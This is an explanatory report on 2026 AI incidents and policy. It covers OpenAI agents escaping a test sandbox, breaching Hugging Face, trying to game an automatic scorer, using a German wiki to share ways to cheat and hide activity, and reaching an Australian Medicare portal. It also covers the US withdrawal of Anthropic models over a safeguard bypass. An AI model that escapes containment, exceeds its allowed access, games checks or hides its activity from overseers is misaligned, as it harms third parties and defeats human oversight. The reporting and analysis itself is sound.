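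The decision delayed a product in a close race, and it was based on OpenAI's own tests. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the same decision under less scrutiny. The news came four days after Australia revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal, and the company had been under scrutiny all summer. Weeks earlier, it had been rolling out a previous Astra model despite finding a similar problem. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, that model's written reasoning had become much less useful for spotting potential misbehaviour. OpenAI evidently treats bad behaviour in a test as a stronger reason to stop than losing the means to detect it.

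### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a developer failing to control its own system. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in, found login details that other people had left exposed online, and used them to enter Hugging Face's internal systems.

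METR and Redwood Research found that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a way to produce answers to a test without solving the problems. The agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it would accept those answers. Early news reports had suggested that they were looking for the correct answers. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

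The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents or Hugging Face did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training leave one another messages on an internal service, and some reach the internet without permission | An internal team observes examples of both |
| 27 June | Agents explore OpenAI's research network | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
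| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy activity knocks the internal service offline | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, rebuild it and restart the tests |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and reach the internet again | Nothing until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing until 19 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
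| 19 July | Agents gain wide access to OpenAI's own research systems | A security alert leads staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face compares evidence with OpenAI | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although it knew nothing about the test and had no access to OpenAI's records. On 17 July, OpenAI's security staff asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been a victim too, which shows how little they understood, since OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI alerted it, according to Reuters reporting in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. An OpenAI spokeswoman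 said at the time that the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but wouldn't name them. OpenAI's timeline, published a month later, agrees with Reuters on the dates of the attack but includes the 17 July enquiry, whereas Reuters put the first contact between the companies at around 20 July.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found out, and told the public the next day. This speed counts in its favour, though OpenAI would have struggled to stay silent for long, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

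Parts of OpenAI knew enough to prevent the attack. One team saw the unauthorised messages and internet access in May. On-call staff understood in June that agents from the test were using the message board to move around the network, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. Responders learned in July that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI admits that its incident detection and response leaders did not realise at the time how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the July outage the company thought it had fixed the problem and resumed its work. The agents had a new message board within two days.

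In this case the relevant facts were scattered among a research team, on-call staff and security responders, and the people who could have stopped the tests permanently never saw all the facts together. A developer can therefore hold information that its own decision-makers lack. People who compare companies with regulators often overlook this and treat the company as a single well-informed person.

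OpenAI had also long used AI models to monitor one another's written reasoning, but mostly when its staff were using agents to write code, and much less in research tests. Judging its own product in hindsight, OpenAI now says that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that estimate is right, the failure had less to do with a lack of know-how than with where OpenAI had chosen to use the monitoring.

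OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered. If the people on call can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the staff who received the June alert would have had to justify continuing. But this is another promise OpenAI made to itself, and outsiders can't easily see whether it pauses any work.

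According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached "critical" ability in cybersecurity, the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework. That level requires safeguards while a model is still in development. One test for it is whether a model can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with little human direction. OpenAI's own report describes agents that could work together to attack "hardened production environments". But OpenAI's leadership decides which level applies, on the advice of an internal safety group.

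### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent, and no developer was required to do as much. But the terms were narrow. Nolan reports that three researchers spent a few days at OpenAI's offices and could study only events from 7 to 13 July.

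That week includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June, the discovery of 5 July or the response after 16 July. The reviewers could therefore learn a great deal about how the agents behaved but much less about how OpenAI did. The public relies on OpenAI's own report and on what staff told journalists for information about the warnings the company missed. To OpenAI's credit, the report includes embarrassing facts, such as the June decision to let the test continue. According to Forlini, it doesn't include the instructions that researchers gave the agents.

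David Krueger told Nolan that groups like METR depend on companies for access and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing that access. But there's no sign that these reviewers softened their findings, and their account of the agents' motives was more disturbing than the one in the press.

### The German wiki

While OpenAI was explaining the Hugging Face attack, it knew of another incident that it had not made public. In May, OpenAI agents had begun using DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers, as a message board. They exchanged advice on how to cheat at tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator started deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

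Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 of these edits in late August by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. Reuters published their findings on 4 September. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, cites people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in the report on that attack.

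The next day OpenAI confirmed the incident. It said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish a framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). When Satter asked why it had waited until after the Reuters story, the company did not immediately reply.

The evidence about the incident in Stan (2026), *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points at least as strongly to a failure of disclosure as to the failure of detection that the headline suggests. According to Nolan, the researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. They inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. The activity began in May and lasted about two months, so the discovery would have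 been around July. OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the incident, and the website visits are only circumstantial evidence. If the inference is right, OpenAI used its superior knowledge to stop the agents but didn't share it with anyone else who might have learned from it.

After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer their questions. If the people who handled the letter knew about the wiki incident, an honest answer would have told Congress about it before Reuters learned of it.

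OpenAI became more open afterwards. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers may have had as many incidents and published fewer, so the number disclosed is a poor basis for ranking companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists a report that the UK AI Security Institute saw unintended hacking in tests of both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model.

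### The Medicare portal

In the third incident, on 18 June, an internal OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model had been researching how much Australia spends per person on medicines for skin conditions and was having trouble finding the figures. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when it was reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September.

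OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that its agent had got into a Medicare portal in June, and another four to tell the Australian government. The first delay shows that it didn't know what its own models were doing. The second is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the incident. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister. Marles said that Altman didn't mention the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

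The government also lost time after OpenAI's warning arrived, so a faster warning would have helped only if somebody had been ready to receive it. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. They read the email on 11 September, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and informed the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports these dates from documents the government tabled in parliament.

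The harm seems to have been small. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mainly that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach.

It isn't certain that the agent hacked anything. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived copies of the portal and found that its code directed visitors to a guest connection that needed no password, so the agent may have partly followed a route the site offered. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was still unclear whether this was a hack. After that analysis, OpenAI published a fuller account in which it said the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. Neither OpenAI nor the government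 has released the activity logs that could resolve the question.

In its first email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its later, fuller account it said the model had retrieved some. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI learned more as it investigated, which supports its wish to finish before reporting. But an agency that relied on a company's first report could fail to replace credentials that a model had retrieved, which it would need to do at once.

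OpenAI says its agents also reached three other Australian government systems. One belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which OpenAI didn't tell until 24 September because it thought the agents had reached only public data there and the case fell below its threshold for disclosure. It also says separate attempts to get around the institute's access controls failed, but an institution might reasonably want to hear about failed attempts too. OpenAI set the threshold itself, and Bot Mutiny notes that the company hasn't said what it is.

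### Whether any law required a report

No American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover them. Those laws focus on catastrophic harm, and in these incidents nobody died and no one else obtained a dangerous model. A legislature that wants companies to report near misses will have to require it explicitly.

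European law is less clear. According to Nolan, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two for the most severe. The accompanying Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but Constantin points out that thousands of messages on an obscure website don't clearly fit either category. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit better, but the system mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the doubts about whether the Act covers purely internal models apply.

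On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. The Institute for Law & AI has criticized OpenAI for failing to report an incident from May. If that was the wiki incident, OpenAI did eventually report it, but it is unclear whether it did so before or after Reuters published. If it reported before, the legal duty worked better than the company's voluntary practice, because European officials knew what the American public and Congress did not.

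In Australia, a government taskforce is investigating whether the Medicare access broke the law and whether current law is adequate. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, discusses how criminal and privacy law might apply when an AI model gains unauthorised access. Privacy law is unlikely to help much when the data is aggregated and identifies nobody. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

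Most of OpenAI's silence was therefore probably lawful, which strengthens the case for having rules. The company had told the public that it took safety seriously and shared what it learned, but there was no outside standard for what that required when an agent misbehaved. OpenAI itself complained that the industry had no such standard, though it could have written one at any time and began only after outsiders had found the wiki.

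### What the staff say

Some of the people who know frontier models best work at the developers and disagree with their employers. According to a New York Times report summarised by the AI Incident Database, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack, and the executives ignored them. Executives at a large company presumably receive many warnings that never prove correct, and the ones that do are easier to remember. Still, this is a second instance in which OpenAI did not act on what people inside the company knew.

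In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Their public statements differ more on whether Anthropic is handling the danger responsibly than on how large the danger is.

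By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is unusually relevant because outsiders depend heavily on such reports, and a disclosure law would too.

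Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

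Axios didn't establish how many employees hold these views, and unhappy staff are more likely than contented ones to talk to reporters. But employees who own shares have a financial reason to say the opposite, which makes the account more believable, as do OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and the published incidents.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The summer's events support that last point, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but only the developers would be in a position to notice when something goes wrong with the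 most capable models.

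## How governments have acted on frontier models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after the company released them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Government testers had already examined Fable 5, so the episode shows what officials do when they have some knowledge of a possibly dangerous model. But most of the people who described the decision to reporters spoke anonymously and had an interest in defending one side.

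### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a week before the release. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government such models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

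The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for new AI models. The legal site Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

The disclaimer only prevents officials from citing this section as authority for licensing. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The department's action contradicted the policy Trump had announced, but probably not the text of the order.

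### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two models differed only in their safeguards, as did the later 5.2 versions. Fable 5 went to the public, and the less restricted Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. People close to the company told reporters that the government had not objected to the release. One of them told Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that the government had approved it.

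Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the call was about something else. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Jassy repeated his concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said he also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

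Senior officials met at the White House on Friday morning and spent the afternoon on the phone with Dario Amodei. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users worldwide. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

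Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

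### Two accounts of the same day

Officials gave their version mainly to Politico and to Fox Business, for its article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks publicly gave a similar version. Anthropic replied in statements and through people close to the company.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic's side | Officials' side |
|---|---|---|
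| How serious the bypass was | It exposed minor flaws that weaker models could also find | The NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" of a dangerous ability |
| What the government asked for | Withdrawal of both models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat | A fix or a voluntary withdrawal, after hours of "begging" |
| How Anthropic responded | It never refused to fix a problem | It dismissed the bypass as isolated and was reckless |
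| Why the government acted | A misunderstanding, or possibly hostility to the company | A last resort against a company that would not cooperate |

The two sides' accounts conflict less than their language suggests, though they differ on whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat that morning. Politico reported that he asked for more time and information, argued that the bypass was too narrow to matter much, and did not commit to withdrawing the model. An official who believed the danger was urgent could reasonably call that a refusal, but Amodei could just as reasonably say he had refused nothing, since nobody had yet shown him written evidence.

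Anthropic has the stronger public evidence on what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws when given the same tasks. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

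These tests don't show what a skilled attacker could have done with the same bypass, because researchers who want to prove that a safeguard has failed may stop at a mild example. Anthropic says the bypass gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, but Fox Business reports that it unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. The NSA's assessment could help show which account is right, but the public hasn't seen it.

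### Who knew what, and who decided

By Friday afternoon, several groups each had part of the evidence. Anthropic knew how Fable's safeguards had performed in weeks of testing, but it had only verbal evidence of the government's concern and had to work out which report had prompted it. Amazon knew what its researchers had done. Officials had that report and the NSA's opinion of it. CAISI seems to have run its own tests on the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

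Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Lutnick signed the letter at Trump's direction, after discussions that included Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president.

Politicians relied little on CAISI when deciding whether to act, but once the models were offline, they relied on it to judge when the intervention could end. Anthropic's engineers came to Washington hoping to prove they had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, which led to further fixes before agency heads gradually approved them.

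Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is compatible with the official's account, because a safeguard can be much better than all earlier ones and still have a flaw that needs fixing. But it also means that CAISI's praise covered the version that the government took off the market. CAISI has published no assessment of its own, so the public has only Anthropic's account of this verdict.

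Officials also gave different reasons for the order, which would have called for different remedies.

| Reason that officials gave | What would have dealt with it | Position when the controls ended |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass of Fable's safeguards | A technical fix | Anthropic had installed one |
| Use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern | Tighter control over who uses the models | Lutnick was satisfied about "diversion risks" but did not explain what had changed |
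| A suspected Chinese link to an organisation using Mythos | Ending its access | Anthropic says it had done so promptly when asked |
| Government computer systems not ready for such a capable model | Stronger defences | Unclear |

Lutnick gave the military-intelligence reason in his letter. The suspected Chinese link comes from the Washington Post and from Semafor, whose reporting is relayed in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits 'partly' due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026). The Post reported that Anthropic had extended its trusted-partner scheme to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 on the list it showed officials, and that one of these additions was a South Korean telecoms company. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo, in *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After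 Claude Mythos*, therefore treats Amazon's report as the final trigger, though it notes that Amazon's founder owns the Post.

Only the bypass was specific to Fable 5. Foreign spies could try to misuse any strong model, and the South Korean company had access to an earlier version of Mythos. If officials were mainly concerned about who had access to Mythos, a new filter on Fable did not address that. Officials may also have had several worries, with the bypass prompting them to act. Governments often act this way, but it made it hard for Anthropic to know what it had to fix.

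### An export law applied to a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

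Whether the law allows this depends on what counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights are probably controlled technology, but someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only replies to questions, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and calls the government's likely reading "a considerable stretch". Lutnick also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, which is an odd basis for an order that applied to Canadians and Germans.

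In the government's favor, foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about this. Some answers might also count as controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use is an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export law, and he reads this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

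A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether he had the power to impose them.

### OpenAI waits for an answer

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a different process two weeks after Anthropic's withdrawal. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman said it had planned an open launch. The company might have needed to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve each early customer or limit the launch to about 20 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limited launch was on 26 June. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of government process shouldn't "become the long-term default".

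CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the model went on general release two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" because companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A week earlier, however, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

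OpenAI could legally have ignored the request to limit its launch, as the official said, but it had good reason to treat the request as an order. It had just watched the government remove a rival's best products in an afternoon, and an administration official had told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration.

The GPT-5.6 process still had one practical advantage over Anthropic's. Testing came before general release, so millions of users didn't build their work around a model and then lose it overnight. General release came 13 days after limited release.

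### Rules that the public can't read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, as the order required, but still had not published it on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI, which has the best public record of finding flaws in American models, could lose access to them.

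Some of the secrecy is justified. Publishing the NSA's tests of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers might train their models to pass them. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish the rules on which models count, who decides, how long a review can take and how a company can contest the result. In the framework's first week, De Mooy (2026) pressed for answers about it in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

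The Center for American Progress worries more about abuse. If the rules are secret, an administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election but not the opposition, or delay one company's release to help another in which the president's family had invested. The think tank opposes this administration, and its cases are hypothetical. They would be as serious under any other president, and outsiders would struggle to detect them.

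CAISI has become less visible over the same period. The Commerce Department also took down part of a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation, according to Transformer. This happened between Collin Burns's removal after four days in April and the June order to stop publishing assessments. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for publication to resume in a letter that his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that CAISI's findings help outside researchers and had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

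The June order also moved authority away from CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered", and the order does not name the Commerce Department among the bodies for the director to consult. The NSA knows far more than CAISI about cyberattacks, so the choice is defensible for hacking. It makes less sense for dangers closer to what CAISI's researchers study, such as a model that deceives its operators. However, Transformer reports that CAISI will play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, so its influence may recover.

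### What went wrong in June

In the Fable case, officials and the industry had no agreed way to judge how bad a bypass has to be before a model should come off the market. Sceptics of regulation could cite the case as proof that governments don't understand AI, but that explanation doesn't fit the facts well, because the government had tested Fable before its release, CAISI had tested it again, and the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings.

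Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could learn of it.

The argument on 12 June was mostly about the first two. With an agreed scale, Amodei and Bessent might have spent their calls comparing test results instead of disputing whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously. Someone would still have to choose the score at which a government should act, and the companies drafting the scale have a reason to prefer a high score.

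Officials may also have ignored knowledge they already had. Transformer reported that CAISI had little influence, which supports this, but nobody has published what CAISI told officials before the decision. If CAISI reported that the safeguards were excellent, officials overrode their own experts, but if it found weaknesses, they may have paid it more attention than Transformer's sources realised.

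Political hostility is a plausible motive for the export controls. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the controls by celebrating his earlier break with the company. Officials initially had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. Transformer wrote in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked.

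There is also evidence against that explanation. OpenAI had much better relations with the administration and still faced restrictions two weeks later. Bessent, who pressed Amodei hardest, had earlier helped repair relations with Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he and Wiles later pushed the Commerce Department to restore access. Sacks said the old feuds had nothing to do with the decision. An administration trying to destroy Anthropic would probably not have lifted the controls in 18 days. Hostility may well have made officials less willing to give Amodei the extra time he wanted. That would be enough to change the outcome, even if hostility was not the main reason for it.

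The lack of a legal procedure is the best-supported explanation. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to release a model. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the case showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as CyberScoop reports in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The foundation and Padilla both generally support technological progress, and neither was simply defending Anthropic.

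Even if CAISI had had ten times the staff, Jassy would still have phoned the White House, and the same officials would still have decided by evening. But if the law had required the government to put its evidence in writing, weigh its own testers' findings and choose the narrowest adequate remedy, the order might have covered only Fable, or given Anthropic a few days to fix the bypass. These requirements would also have made it easier to tell whether politics had played a part, because officials would have had to give one set of reasons and apply it to other companies.

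Procedures take time, and delay could do harm in a real emergency. The government went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, whereas OpenAI took weeks to stop agents that were causing trouble inside its own network. Few people would want an agency to wait for a hearing while criminals used a model to attack hospitals. A law could allow an immediate but temporary order and require the government to justify it soon afterwards. Anthropic's position is close to this. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but complained that the process was neither transparent nor "grounded in technical facts".

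### Did the intervention improve safety?

The case that it did starts with the new safeguard. Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to the official, CAISI and the NSA rejected earlier changes, so Anthropic would probably have stopped at a weaker fix if left to judge for itself.

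Anthropic also made promises it might not have made otherwise. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier access to the models and their safeguards, along with staff to help them. It will promptly tell officials about serious bypasses of safeguards and supply computing power for government research. It is also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels people use to report bypasses. These commitments are all voluntary, and some extend nearly two years of existing cooperation.

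Sam Altman gave similar evidence about GPT-5.6, saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration and calling the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Together with the rejected fixes at Anthropic, his remarks suggest that government specialists can find ways for a leading developer to improve its models, even with far fewer resources. However, Altman didn't say what the changes were, and he had reason to be polite to people who could delay his next model.

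The benefit may still have been small. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws that Fable found in Amazon's report, so an attacker blocked from using Fable for this task gets the same help unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The fix did little to reduce danger if Anthropic is right about how little the bypass achieved, but it was valuable if the bypass could have led to something worse, as officials feared.

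Anthropic says the classifier flags more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. As an invented example, suppose Fable receives 10 million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the technique. The classifier would stop 99 of those. If it also wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the rest, it would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each harmful one. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked users, so most of them get a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

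Security workers probably lose the most, because their legitimate work looks most like an attack. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the open letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. Some professionals had already complained that the original safeguards were too strict, and CyberScoop expects the tighter filter to make Fable even harder to use for defence. If a filter stops defenders from finding flaws that attackers can find with Kimi or another freely available model, it could make software less secure overall.

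Everyone also lost access to Fable for almost three weeks, including American allies who had no part in the dispute. It is hard to compare that loss with the danger, because nobody has shown that anyone misused the bypass before the shutdown.

### The European Union since August

The EU had no power to act when Fable appeared, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August, a month after Anthropic restored the model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, if the AI Office finds that a developer has broken the rules or that a model poses a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, a power that Washington had to improvise.

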